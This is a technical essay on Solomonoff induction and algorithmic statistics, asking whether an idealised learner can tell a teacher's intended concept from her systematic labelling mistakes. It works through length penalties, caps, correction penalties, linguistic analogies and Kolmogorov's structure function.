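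The predictor also learns common mistakes before rare ones. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 bits describe huskies in snow and account for four-fifths of Alice's mistakes, while the other 1,800 bits describe rarer habits. A hypothesis with only the husky rule takes 1,200 bits and treats 1 per cent of the labels as noise, which adds 0.081 bits per label. It leads from about 1,300 pictures, and concept with noise never leads. Including the rarer habits shortens the total description only after about 22,000 pictures.

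Because of dominance, reweighting the same hypotheses cannot make the learner keep concept with noise for ever. A learner that always forecast Alice's labels as concept with noise does would lose 0.286 bits per label, so after about 10,500 labels its loss would exceed the guaranteed limit of 3,000 bits. Giving the labeller a smaller starting weight raises the limit and delays the change, but a Bayesian learner will still eventually predict the mistakes as long as that weight is above zero and stays fixed while the data grow. Setting λ above 1, so that each bit of program length counts for more than one bit of fit, alters this calculation, and a later section examines whether it helps.

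### Random slips

The outcome is different if Alice's mistakes are random. Suppose she recognises every dog, huskies included, but presses the wrong key 5 per cent of the time. Her labels then follow the intended concept with noise, so by the convergence theorem the learner's forecasts approach a 95 per cent chance of "dog" for every dog and 5 per cent for everything else. A learner that guesses the more likely label will then apply the intended concept correctly, even to pictures that Alice got wrong.

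No rule for the slips can overtake concept with noise, because the shortest description of the slips is a list of which labels were wrong. After 10,000 pictures there are about 500 slips. A program that listed them would need about 2,860 extra bits and would save about the same amount of log loss. Both figures grow at the same rate as more pictures arrive, and the list doesn't help predict the next label.

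A careless teacher can therefore be better for this learner than a careful one with a fixed misconception, even if both get 5 per cent of the labels wrong. With enough data, the learner's best guess will be correct for every kind of picture that Alice labels correctly more than half the time. If she marked four in ten huskies in snow "not-dog" at random, the learner would still guess "dog", but if she marked six in ten that way, it would guess "not-dog".

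Whether a mistake is random also depends on what information the hypotheses can use. Suppose Alice's attention lapses on every twentieth picture. In the sequence setting, a short program can count the earlier labels and predict each lapse. In the labelling setting, each hypothesis is given only the current picture, so the same lapses look like noise and the learner never predicts them. Mistakes about huskies in snow cause trouble in either setting, because the husky and the snow are visible in the picture itself. Chater and Vitányi similarly count an influence on speech as random if the learner could not conceivably find a pattern in it, even if one exists.

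### Learning a language from people who make slips

Chater and Vitányi's paper responds to an old argument in linguistics. Children hear many sentences but get little or no useful correction, so it was unclear how they could tell that a sentence they had never heard was ungrammatical and not just unusual. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Chater and Vitányi asked whether Solomonoff's ideal learner, which starts with no knowledge of grammar, could learn a language from examples alone.

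In this model, everything the learner hears is one long string, produced by a process μ that includes the grammar and everything else that affects what people say. The learner predicts each word in turn, and by the convergence theorem its predictions approach those of μ. A second result is that the total probability it gives to ungrammatical next words, over an endless run of speech, is on average at most a constant times K(μ). This follows because a learner that gives probability Δ to words that cannot come next wastes at least log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) bits, and dominance limits the total waste.

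The learner can also make the opposite mistake and badly underestimate the probability of a word that people do say, though it never gives such a word probability zero. Chater and Vitányi show that this too happens only a limited number of times. The expected number of underestimates by a factor of 100 or more is at most about a fifth of K(μ). Finally, a learner that speaks by sampling from its own predictions comes to talk just as the people around it do.

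These results counter the claim that examples alone could never contain enough information, but they assume a learner that nobody could build and an unlimited supply of speech. Chater and Vitányi do not claim that children learn this way, and their results do not show it.

The result about ungrammatical words also assumes that speakers make no mistakes. Linguists distinguish a speaker's *competence*, her knowledge of the language, from her *performance*, what she actually says, including slips. This resembles the distinction between the intended concept and the labeller. Chater and Vitányi assume that the learner hears only grammatical sentences, although they think it may be feasible to extend the result to faulty speech.

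Suppose instead that speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are missing", because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb, but would correct this if they noticed it. The proof about ungrammatical words no longer applies, since it requires such words to have probability zero under μ. The theorems about prediction and speaking still hold. If people say "are" in 5 per cent of these sentences, the learner comes to give it a probability of 5 per cent and to say it just as often.

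A learner could not reliably separate grammatical sentences from slips by accepting every sentence above a certain probability and rejecting the rest. A common slip is more probable than many correct sentences, such as those with clauses nested three deep, which people rarely say.

A learner could also start with different expectations. Perkins and Hunter (2026) model the hypothesis that children expect what they hear to be a noisy version of a restrictive underlying grammar. Such a learner assumes from the start that what it hears may contain mistakes, an assumption that is not built into the universal prior.

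### The concept inside the winning program

A defender of Solomonoff induction could reply that the learner has acquired the concept "dog". The hypothesis that predicts Alice's errors takes 3,000 bits because it contains the 1,000-bit program for "dog" and 2,000 bits about when she departs from it. A person who knew her habit well would also know both things. On this view, the learner has learned nothing wrong, but it reports the program's final output when we wanted an intermediate result.

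This objection may be right about some programs. If the winning program first determines whether the animal is a dog and then reverses the answer for huskies in snow, the first stage contains the information we want. The remaining problem is to extract that information, which a later section discusses. But Solomonoff induction doesn't guarantee that the program has such a stage, and it doesn't identify the stage if there is one.

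A program's score depends only on its output. Consider a program that first checks for snow, a grey coat and pointed ears, prints 0 if it finds them all, and runs a test for dogs only on the remaining pictures. The test never runs on a husky in snow, so whether it would give the right answer there doesn't affect the program's score. A shorter test that fails on such pictures would produce the same output and give the program a higher prior weight. Another program might have no general test for dogs and instead check for each breed separately, counting huskies only when there is no snow. If these programs print the same labels, no further label can change their relative weights, and the learner averages over all of them.

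It is also too easy for a program to contain a concept. Take any rule g for sorting pictures, and let d(x) be 1 where g disagrees with Alice's label and 0 where it agrees. Her labels are then exactly

g(x), reversed wherever d(x) = 1.

If g is "cat", the labeller is "cat" plus a very long list of corrections. "Dog" seems a much better choice because it is short and needs few corrections. But to choose it for that reason, we have to decide how many more corrections to accept for a given reduction in length. Solomonoff induction already counts a bit of length the same as a bit of corrections, and after 7,000 pictures this favours "dog, unless it is a husky in snow", which needs no corrections.

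The theory does not require choosing a component, because its purpose is prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter write that from a purely utilitarian point of view "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance". Chater and Vitányi likewise point out that their ideal learner gives predictions, not the theory of the language that a linguist wants. This makes little difference for the weather, since there is no correct rainfall apart from the actual rainfall. But a pupil needs to know what Alice meant, and her next label may differ from that.

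Someone who could examine the parts of the winning program would still have to recognise the right part. To do that, they would need a reason other than Alice's labels to think that a husky in snow is a dog.

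## A stronger preference for simplicity

Simplicity might supply such a reason. "Dog" is a shorter rule than "dog, unless it is a husky in snow", and someone who finds a simple rule with a patterned set of exceptions may suspect that the exceptions are mistakes. Ordinary Solomonoff induction also prefers the shorter rule, but it drops that rule once the longer one saves more bits of log loss than it adds in length. Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, suggested strengthening the preference in one of a series of notes written between 2023 and 2026. The learner would give each hypothesis h the score

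λ × length(h) + log loss of h on the labels,

and choose the hypothesis with the lowest score. The *length penalty* λ is the number of bits of log loss that one bit of program must save to be worth adding. Ordinary Solomonoff induction has λ = 1. With λ = 3, the 2,000-bit rule for Alice's mistakes would have to save more than 6,000 bits.

Alice's first mistake rules out the exact concept, so Kaarel applies the score to the concept with noise. The hope is that a large enough λ will make the learner settle on this hypothesis and treat her mistakes as noise.

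The learner can apply the penalty in two ways. It can use a steeper prior, 2^(−λL) for a program of L bits, so that with λ = 2 each extra bit quarters the weight, or it can keep the universal prior and raise every likelihood to the power 1/λ, so that the evidence counts for less. Both rank the hypotheses the same way, but the second spreads the weight more evenly among them. This difference hardly matters when the leading hypothesis is hundreds of bits ahead, so the calculations below determine only which hypothesis leads.

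### A short program that avoids the penalty

The problem, as a reader of Kaarel's note pointed out, is that however steeply the learner penalises length, one of its hypotheses is an ordinary universal predictor, which applies no extra penalty. That predictor has a short program. The program can't compute M(x) exactly, but it can approximate M(x) within a time limit, or have the machine fetch random bits and run them as code.

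Suppose this program takes 100 bits. By dominance, its log loss on Alice's labels is at most about 3,000 bits. The table gives the scores in the sequence setting after 10,000 pictures, with λ = 3. The scores cover only the labels, on the assumption that all four hypotheses predict the pictures equally well.

| Hypothesis | Length in bits | 3 × length | Log loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
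| Concept with noise | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,860 | 5,860 |
| Predicts the errors | 3,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Ordinary universal predictor | 100 | 300 | at most 3,000 | at most 3,300 |

Without the last row, the learner would adopt "concept with noise", as Kaarel intended. Instead, it adopts the universal predictor, which has already started to predict Alice's mistakes after about 7,000 pictures. The penalty makes the learner use 300 more bits and has no other effect.

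A different λ does not help. The universal predictor's log loss is never much more than 1,000 + 0.286N, since concept with noise is one of the hypotheses it averages over. Its total is therefore below that of concept with noise, for any number of pictures, whenever

100λ + 1,000 < 1,000λ,

which holds for every λ above about 1.1.

The penalty fails because a string contains no fixed boundary between hypothesis and data. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the random code that gives a hypothesis its weight can also supply the coin tosses that the hypothesis uses. The 3,000 bits that describe Alice's habits add 3,000λ to the sum of penalty and log loss if they count as program, but 3,000 if a 100-bit program reads them as random bits, because they then count as log loss. Whenever λ is above 1, the learner can lower the sum by moving a long enough description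 from the program to the data.

Banning universal predictors from the list of hypotheses would not solve this, because many modest learning programs have the same effect. One such program gives each new picture the label of the most similar earlier picture. It contains no description of dogs, huskies or snow, but it will copy Alice's mistake as soon as the string contains a few examples of it.

Kaarel accepts the objection for the sequence setting but has some hope for the labelling setting, because of its separate randomness.

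### Separate randomness for each picture

Suppose a program picks one of two rules, "always 1" or "always 0", by coin toss, and Alice's first ten labels are all 1. If the program tosses the coin once and uses the result throughout, it gives ten 1s a probability of 1/2, a log loss of 1 bit. With separate randomness, it must toss again for each picture, so the probability is (1/2)^10 and the loss is 10 bits.

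The 100-bit universal predictor has the same problem. In the labelling setting, it would have to produce the rule for Alice's labels by chance again for each picture, so its forecast for a given picture is the same after 10,000 labels as at the start. A hypothesis must contain the rule to use it on every picture, and the learner then penalizes the hypothesis by λ for each bit of the rule.

Any hypothesis that can compute its own probabilities and gives a probability of more than one half to Alice's actual label on every picture must be almost as long as the shortest program that outputs her labels exactly. Adding an instruction to print the likelier label, which might take 20 bits, turns the hypothesis into such a program. If the shortest one takes 3,000 bits, the hypothesis must take at least 2,980. The argument fails in the sequence setting, because the program with the added instruction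 needs the earlier labels as input, and they can supply information that its code leaves out.

Separate randomness alone does not keep out the mistakes. With λ = 1, the usual limit on total prediction error still applies, and *from slt to ait nn generalisation out of distribution* points out that it holds for any choice of inputs. The labelling setting only ensures that a learner with a larger λ cannot avoid the larger penalty.

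The loophole reopens if the inputs include earlier examples. Suppose each input consists of a new picture and 8,000 pictures Alice has already labelled. A hypothesis still treats the inputs separately, but the 100-bit universal predictor can now learn her habits from the labelled pictures in each input. It loses almost nothing on the new label, so its total after 10,000 inputs is little more than 100λ bits. With only 4,000 labelled pictures per input, it would make the same forecasts as concept with noise, and with 20 it would do little better than guessing. The simpler program that copies the label of the most similar picture might need far fewer labelled pictures.

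Fixed programs that learn from their inputs exist in practice. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) used universal Turing machines to generate training data for neural networks, aiming to build Solomonoff induction into the networks. Such a network can learn a new pattern from its input without further training. A designer who wants the protection of the labelling setting therefore has to keep Alice's other labels out of each input, including any that appear in captions or file names.

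### The range of λ that works

Assume that the designer has done so. With the lengths from before (1,000 bits for the concept, another 2,000 for the error rule and 5 per cent of labels wrong), the totals after N pictures are

- N for guessing,
- λa + h(ε)N for concept with noise,
- λ(a + e) for the hypothesis that predicts the errors.

Concept with noise beats the hypothesis that predicts the errors if h(ε)N is less than λe, and it beats guessing if λa is less than (1 − h(ε))N. Together these conditions give

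N × h(ε) / e < λ < N × (1 − h(ε)) / a.

For 10,000 pictures, λ must lie between 2,860/2,000 and 7,140/1,000, or roughly between 1.4 and 7.1.

| λ | Guessing | Concept with noise | Predicts the errors | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,860 | 3,000 | Predicts the errors |
| 3 | 10,000 | 5,860 | 9,000 | Concept with noise |
| 8 | 10,000 | 10,860 | 24,000 | Guessing |

Dividing the score by λ gives length plus 1/λ times the log loss. An ordinary learner with N/λ pictures would get the same totals if 5 per cent of its labels were also wrong. A learner with λ = 3 and 10,000 pictures therefore makes the choice that ordinary Solomonoff induction would make after about 3,300. For an ordinary learner, the hypothesis "concept with noise" leads between 1,400 and 7,000 pictures, so the penalty keeps it in the lead at 10,000. The penalty has some advantage over throwing away two-thirds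 of the pictures, since chance matters less in a larger sample, but it can't make the learner choose a hypothesis that would never have led with λ = 1.

If the error rule takes only 300 bits, concept with noise does not win at any λ. It would need a λ above 9.5 to beat the hypothesis that predicts the errors, and one below 7.1 to beat guessing. As λ rises, the learner predicts Alice's mistakes until λ reaches about 7.7, and then it starts to guess. More data would not help, because both limits grow in proportion to N.

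Even in the original case, a λ between 1.4 and 7.1 excludes the errors only if no short part of the error rule explains a large share of them. The learner can adopt one part of the rule without the rest. Suppose, as before, that 200 of the 2,000 bits describe huskies in snow and account for four-fifths of the mistakes. Over 10,000 pictures, adding this part alone saves about 2,060 bits of log loss, or 10.3 for each bit of program. Only a λ above 10.3 would exclude it, and a λ that high would also exclude "dog".

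Kaarel says the idea may work in some toy cases, but other short hypotheses may defeat it. Kaarel also considers it very unlikely to come close to solving the whole problem.

### Why λ must grow with the data

A fixed λ only postpones the point at which the learner adopts the errors. The hypothesis that predicts them overtakes concept with noise after

N = λe / h(ε)

pictures. This is about 21,000 for λ = 3 and 70,000 for λ = 10.

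To keep concept with noise in the lead indefinitely, λ has to grow in proportion to the number of pictures, as Kaarel recognises. Write λ = cN and divide the score by N. The learner then minimises

c × length(h) + average log loss per label,

and c must lie between h(ε)/e and (1 − h(ε))/a, here about 0.00014 and 0.00071. With c = 0.0005, an extra bit of program must improve the average forecast by 0.0005 bits per label, whether Alice has labelled 10,000 pictures or 10 million.

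This learner's prior depends on how many labels it will see, so it no longer learns by Bayes' rule from one fixed set of weights. It avoids the dominance argument because the weight of the 3,000-bit hypothesis, 2^−3000λ, now shrinks as fast as the evidence for it accumulates.

But the same change also stops the learner from picking up detail that belongs to the concept. With c = 0.0005, the learner makes the same choices as an ordinary learner that never sees more than 2,000 pictures. It can't adopt any hypothesis longer than 2,000 bits, because guessing would have a lower total. Even if Alice never made a mistake, the learner would not exactly learn a word that took 2,500 bits to state, however many examples she gave.

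The rule also needs to keep the penalty λ from falling below 1. After 1,000 pictures, c = 0.0005 would give λ = 0.5, so the penalty for each bit of program would be half of what that bit could save. A program that just stored Alice's labels would then score better than guessing, even if she had chosen every label by coin toss.

It is hard to see how a designer would choose c, because the allowed range depends on the lengths of the concept and the error rule and on the share of labels that are wrong, none of which the designer knows in advance. The standard way to set such a number is to hold back some labels, try several values, and keep the one that best predicts the held-back labels. But Alice's held-back labels contain the same mistakes, so this test would favour a penalty low enough for the learner to learn the mistakes as part of the concept. A sensible alternative would be to choose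 the value that works best on words whose labels an expert has checked, but this assumes that the concept "dog" and its error rule are about as long as those for the checked words.

### Caps and bends

Instead of penalizing length, the learner could exclude every program above a fixed length and choose the one with the lowest log loss among the rest. If the only hypotheses are the three in the table, the learner will choose concept with noise under any cap from 1,000 to 2,999 bits, however many pictures Alice labels.

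Kaarel regards a cap as in a sense equivalent to a length penalty, which is right in one direction. If some λ selects a program of L bits, a cap of L bits selects it too, because any program no longer than that with a lower log loss would also have had a lower score. But caps can succeed in more cases than penalties. When the error rule takes 300 bits, a cap between 1,000 and 1,299 bits selects concept with noise, although no λ does.

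Caps also have to be set more precisely. With a cap of 900 bits, the learner can't use "dog" and must settle for a cruder rule. With a cap of 1,250 bits, it has room for the 200-bit rule about huskies in snow and will include it. Even with a cap of 1,100 bits, the learner will use the spare 100 to reduce the log loss, perhaps by recording a few of Alice's random slips. A learner with λ above 1 would not record them, because doing so saves no more bits than it takes up.

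Kaarel also considers using the data to decide where to stop, by plotting the lowest log loss achievable at each program length. Over 10,000 pictures, the first 1,000 bits of program reduce log loss by 7,140 bits, or 7.1 per bit of program. The next 2,000 reduce it by 2,860, or 1.4 per bit. The curve bends at 1,000 bits, where "dog" is complete, and the slopes on either side of the bend are the limits on λ.

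A real curve would have other bends. Suppose a 100-bit rule, "furry with four legs", gets 80 per cent of Alice's labels right. It would save about 28 bits of log loss for each bit of program, and the remaining 900 bits of "dog" would save 4.8 each. The sharpest bend would then come at the crude rule, and a third would come at 3,000 bits, where every label is explained and longer programs save nothing. The curve does not show which bend marks the concept Alice is teaching. When the error rule takes 300 bits, the slope becomes steeper after "dog" is complete, instead of flatter.

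In the sequence setting, the search finds nothing because each bit removed from the program adds about one bit of log loss, so the sum of program length and log loss stays nearly constant until the description is complete.

### Rare truths and common errors

As the length penalty λ rises, the learner first drops the parts of a hypothesis that reduce log loss least for their length. It applies this criterion equally to parts that describe the concept and parts that describe the teacher's mistakes. Since true exceptions can be much rarer than errors, the learner may lose the exceptions while still modeling the errors.

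Suppose the 1,000-bit program for "dog" fails to recognise Komondors, sheepdogs whose long corded coats make them look like mops, and that another 200 bits would correct this. Alice correctly labels Komondors 1, and they appear in 0.2 per cent of her pictures. Huskies in snow appear in 4 per cent, and she always mistakenly labels them 0. The rule for this mistake also takes 200 bits. Another 1 per cent of her labels are wrong for reasons that no short rule captures.

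After 100,000 pictures, the learner can choose among these hypotheses, each with noise for whatever it leaves unexplained:

| Hypothesis | Length | Log loss | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 20 | Total, λ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | about 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Basic "dog" | 1,000 | 29,480 | 30,480 | 49,480 | 109,480 |
| "Dog" with Komondors | 1,200 | 28,640 | 29,840 | 52,640 | 124,640 |
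| "Dog" with the husky mistake | 1,200 | 9,380 | 10,580 | 33,380 | 105,380 |
| "Dog" with both | 1,400 | 8,080 | 9,480 | 36,080 | 120,080 |

At λ = 1, the learner includes both rules, so it recognises Komondors and reproduces the mistake about huskies. When λ passes about 6.5, the learner drops the Komondor rule but keeps the mistake. When λ reaches about 75, it stops identifying dogs altogether.

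The learner never chooses "dog" with Komondors, the hypothesis that best matches the concept Alice is teaching. It is exactly as long as "dog" with the husky mistake, but its log loss is more than 19,000 bits higher, so it scores worse at every value of λ. Capping the length doesn't change this. Whenever a true exception and an error take the same number of bits to state, the learner will favour whichever affects more pictures.

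Languages have many exceptions of this kind. The past tense of "smite" is "smote", which people rarely say, while "between you and I" is a common mistake by the standards of formal English. A child who kept only the patterns that saved the most bits would learn the mistake but not "smote".

Choosing the pictures differently might correct the imbalance, and the choice matters a great deal when λ is large. If Komondors were as common as huskies in snow, the rule for Komondors would save as much as the mistake does, and if huskies in snow were rare, the learner might never pick up the mistake. But a designer who knew to show fewer huskies in snow would already know where Alice goes wrong, and could correct her labels instead.

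The objection rules out a length penalty as a general method for separating concepts from errors. The penalty can still help when the designer has good reason to think that the concept has no rare exceptions and that the errors are complicated, as they might be when someone teaching a simple rule makes many unrelated mistakes.

### What statisticians use the penalty for

Statisticians have long used scores of the same form. In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover published a theory of estimators that choose from a list the probability distribution giving the shortest two-part description of the data. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* says that Barron and Cover assume description length is the right measure of complexity.

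Barron and Cover also considered multiplying the length by a λ above 1. According to *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, this heavier penalty makes the estimate more stable, and they obtained rates of convergence for it, but showed only a weak form of convergence for λ = 1. Alice's random slips suggest why. With λ = 1, the penalty for listing the slips in a program is about equal to the improvement in fit, so a lucky coincidence can put that program ahead of the true rule. With λ = 2, the penalty for the list is twice the improvement, and a coincidence large enough to make up the difference is extremely unlikely.

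*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states this as a condition on the prior. If w(θ) is the weight of candidate θ, the sum of w(θ)^η over all candidates must be finite for some η below 1, and the candidates close to the truth must have enough weight. A length penalty λ above 1 satisfies the first part. With w = 2^−λL and η = 1/λ, each term becomes 2^−L. These are the weights of the universal prior, which sum to at most 1.

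The resulting guarantee concerns the true source of the data. Barron and Cover's *index of resolvability* is the smallest value, over all candidates, of

(average extra log loss per observation) + λ × length / N,

where the extra loss is measured against the true source. When λ is above 1, the distance between the chosen distribution and the true one shrinks at least as fast as this index. Take λ = 2. After 10,000 pictures, the sum is 0.286 + 0.2 = 0.486 for concept with noise and 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 for the labeller. After 100,000 pictures, it is 0.306 for concept with noise and 0.06 for the labeller, and from then on only the labeller's value keeps falling towards zero. The theorem therefore promises that the learner will find Alice's habits, mistakes included. *A Tight Excess Risk Bound via a Unified PAC-Bayesian-Rademacher-Shtarkov-MDL Complexity* (2017) derives the same rates from a more general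 result, and notes that they apply to well-specified models, in which the true source is one of the candidates.

This purpose needs only a small penalty. A bound in *Information Theory of Penalized Likelihoods and its Statistical Implications* (2014) uses twice the traditional penalty for each parameter of a model, though any factor above 1 would work with a larger constant. *Conditional Density Estimation by Penalized Likelihood Model Selection and Applications* (2011) covers predicting an output from an input, which is close to the labelling setting. There, a penalty proportional to the number of parameters is enough, with a factor that stays constant as the amount of data grows or rises at most logarithmically. Logarithmic growth is far too slow to stop the learner from adopting Alice's mistakes. If λ were log₂ N, the learner would adopt the 2,000-bit error rule after about 118,000 pictures.

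The statistician Peter Grünwald has studied the version that weakens the evidence instead of steepening the prior. A *tempered posterior* multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by its likelihood raised to a power η below 1, which corresponds to λ = 1/η. Grünwald proposed it for misspecified models, in which every candidate is wrong. An example is a model in which all measurements are equally noisy, applied to data where some are much noisier than others. Ordinary Bayesian learning can then favour needlessly complicated candidates that predict badly, and tempering can help the learner find the candidate closest to the true source.

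Solomonoff induction does not have this problem with Alice, because her labelling behaviour is one of its hypotheses. The problem could arise if a designer allowed only simple concepts with independent noise, and none of them described her exactly. Tempering might then help the learner find the allowed concept that best predicts her labels. If the allowed concepts included "dog, unless it is a husky in snow", the learner would choose that over "dog", because it predicts her labels better.

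## Penalising explanations of mistakes

A length penalty charges for the Komondor rule and the husky mistake at the same rate, so it can't keep one and drop the other. A second proposal is to charge extra only for explanations of mistakes. Each hypothesis then has a *core*, the rule for what counts as a dog, and a *correction*, which describes where Alice's labels depart from that rule. The learner minimises

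length(core) + κ × length(correction) + log loss,

where κ (kappa) is the number of bits that each bit of correction counts for. When κ is 1, this is the ordinary score. When κ is large, the learner treats a mistake as noise even if a short rule would explain it.

The table applies this score to the earlier example of 100,000 pictures with rare Komondors and more common huskies in snow.

| Hypothesis | Core | Correction | Log loss | Total, κ = 1 | Total, κ = 150 |
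|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic "dog" | 1,000 | 0 | 29,480 | 30,480 | 30,480 |
| "Dog" with Komondors | 1,200 | 0 | 28,640 | 29,840 | 29,840 |
| "Dog", husky mistake as correction | 1,000 | 200 | 9,380 | 10,580 | 40,380 |
| "Dog" with Komondors, husky mistake as correction | 1,200 | 200 | 8,080 | 9,480 | 39,280 |
| "Dog" with Komondors, husky mistake in the core | 1,400 | 0 | 8,080 | 9,480 | 9,480 |

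Without the last row, a κ of 150, or any other value above about 103, would select "dog" with Komondors, the hypothesis that no length penalty can select. κ has no upper limit because the extra penalty does not apply to the core. The minimum κ rises with the number of pictures, but a designer could avoid this by banning corrections and allowing only a core with noise.

The hypothesis in the last row makes the same predictions as the one above it, but its rule for what counts as a dog is "dog, unless it is a husky in snow". It contains no correction to penalise, so no value of κ can displace it. The proposal therefore needs a way to distinguish a hypothesis's core from its correction.

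### Describing a string in two parts

*Algorithmic statistics* is a branch of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity that studies how to divide a single string into structure and noise. Kolmogorov outlined it in talks in 1973 and 1974 but published little about it. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs his ideas from a short abstract, other people's reports and a photograph of his blackboard.

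In this theory, a model of a string x is a finite set A that contains x. To describe x, one first specifies the set, which takes K(A) bits, and then says which member of the set x is, which takes log₂ |A| bits, where |A| is the number of members. The total can't be shorter than the shortest description of x, apart from a constant:

K(A) + log₂ |A| ≥ K(x).

Semenov and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. After 1,000 tosses, it takes about 10 bits to state the number of 1s, and about 913 more to give the position of the actual sequence in a list of all sequences with that many 1s. This 923-bit description is shorter than the 1,000-bit sequence itself and, with high probability, close to the shortest possible. The set of sequences with that many 1s is therefore a good model of the tosses.

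A model can also be a probability distribution, as in the rest of Solomonoff's theory. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, prove that using sets instead makes only a small difference, on the order of the logarithm of the string's length in bits. The figures below omit differences of that size.

Consider a string s that consists of 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros. Its complexity is about 1,000 bits, since the zeros take almost nothing to describe. Many sets contain it:

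| Model of s | Bits to specify the set | Bits to pick out s | Total | Randomness deficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000-bit strings | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All 2,000-bit strings whose second half is zeros | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| The same set without one unrelated random member | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| The strings in the second row that share their first 400 bits with s | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 0 |
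| Only s | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The *randomness deficiency* of x in A measures how far x is from being a typical member:

log₂ |A| − K(x | A),

where K(x | A) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given A. Among all 2,000-bit strings, s is very untypical, because almost none of the others ends in 1,000 zeros. Among the strings whose second half is zeros, nothing distinguishes s from the rest, and its deficiency is zero.

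A good model needs more than a low deficiency. The model in the third row fits s well, but it takes 1,000 bits to specify which irrelevant string is missing. A *sufficient statistic* is a model whose total is as short as the shortest description of the data, here about 1,000 bits. The models in the second, fourth and fifth rows are all sufficient statistics. The *minimal sufficient statistic* is the simplest of them, "the second half is zeros". The model that contains only s is also sufficient, but it treats 1,000 random bits as structure.

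Nobody can compute a randomness deficiency, because it depends on a shortest program. Vereshchagin and Shen point out that scientists with rival explanations can still compare their totals, since they know the lengths of their own descriptions. They also prove that if a model's total is longer than its randomness deficiency would justify, as in the third row, there is a simpler model with a shorter total. This connects the search for typical models with the search for short two-part descriptions.

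### Kolmogorov's structure function

The *structure function* gives, for each number k, the size of the smallest model that one can specify in k bits:

H_k(x) = min { log₂ |A| : x is in A and K(A) ≤ k }.

H_k(s) is about 1,000 when k is close to zero, 600 when k is 400, and 0 when k reaches 1,000. Each bit added to the model removes one bit from the rest of the description, so the total k + H_k(s) stays at 1,000. A structure function is *flat* when the total k + H_k(x) reaches K(x) at a very small k and stays there as k grows.

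For some 2,000-bit strings of complexity 1,000, however, the total stays at 2,000 until k reaches 1,000, and then drops to 1,000. The only good model of such a string is the string itself. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings antistochastic, and show that every curve between these two extremes also occurs, as long as H_k falls by at least one bit for each bit of k and the curve is simple to describe.

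Kolmogorov called a string random in a negative sense if it has no short description, and in a positive sense if it is also a typical member of a simple set. According to Vitányi's *Meaningful Information*, Kolmogorov doubted that strings random only in the negative sense occur in nature.

### Why an explainable mistake is not noise

In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi describe the aim as extracting all the regularity from the data, so that only "meaningless randomness" remains. On this view, Alice's confusion about huskies belongs in the model because it is regular.

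The calculation confirms this. Suppose she has labelled 10,000 pictures, 500 of them wrongly, and take the pictures themselves as given. Concept with noise corresponds to the set of all label strings that differ from "dog" on 500 pictures. The set takes 1,000 bits to specify, and picking out a member takes about 2,860. But anyone who has the set can describe Alice's labels with the 2,000-bit error rule, so her randomness deficiency is

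2,860 − 2,000 = 860 bits.

Her labels are therefore unusual for the set. Her mistakes follow a rule, but in most of the set's labellings the mistakes fall on an arbitrary mix of pictures.

After only 4,000 pictures, the deficiency would have been about zero. A list of her 200 mistakes would take about 1,140 bits, less than the rule, so the mistakes would still count as noise (assuming no shorter rule covers a large share of them). Whether they count as noise depends on whether there are enough of them for a rule to be shorter than a list, not on whether the labels are wrong.

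In Vitányi's example of a record of planetary observations, the model contains the laws of gravity and the rest of the description contains the measurement errors. Suppose the telescope sags in cold weather and shifts every winter reading by the same amount. A short rule predicts the shift, so the model will include that rule along with the laws of gravity. An astronomer would call the shift an error because it comes from the telescope and not the planet, but the theory does not contain that distinction.

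Gács and colleagues acknowledge that data can be divided in many ways. In a painting, the relevant information may be the scene, the brush strokes or even finer detail, depending on the viewer's interest. They look for a mathematical condition that forces a sensible division, and they propose minimal sufficiency. That condition ignores what anyone is interested in, whereas Alice's pupil is interested in dogs and not in Alice. A penalty on corrections has to separate facts about the animals from facts about the teacher, and both kinds of fact can be perfectly regular.

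### A trivial model that fits almost everything

Minimal sufficient statistics have a deeper problem, which is that they usually contain almost no information about the data.

Suppose a 3,000-bit program prints Alice's 10,000 labels within 10^30 steps, and no shorter program prints them. A short program can list every label string that programs of up to 3,000 bits print within 10^30 steps, by running each of those programs until the time limit. This would take far too long in practice, but complexity measures only program length. Specifying the set of listed strings takes perhaps a few dozen bits, and picking out one member takes about 3,000.

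The total is as short as possible, so this set is a sufficient statistic, and a far simpler one than "dog". Yet it contains no information about dogs, huskies or Alice. The concept and the mistakes are both in the 3,000 bits that pick out her labels. Vereshchagin and Shen credit Charles Bennett with the general observation that a string has a simple model if an incompressible program prints it quickly.

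The construction fails only for strings whose short programs run for an extraordinarily long time, so long that even the time limit takes many bits to state. Such strings contain information about the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no computer can solve in general. Let 𝓗 be the infinite sequence that records the answer for every program. The information it has about x is

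I(x : 𝓗) = K(x) − K(x | 𝓗),

the number of bits that one could save in describing x by consulting 𝓗.

Gács and colleagues proved a limit on the size of the minimal sufficient statistic, which Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, restates. Apart from smaller terms, its complexity is at most

K(K(x)) + I(x : 𝓗).

The first term, the complexity of the number K(x), is only about 20 bits when K(x) is 3,000. A string with little information about the halting problem therefore has a nearly flat structure function. This holds whether the string is a set of labels, a recording or a page of text, so we can learn almost nothing from the shape of the curve about how the string divides into structure and noise.

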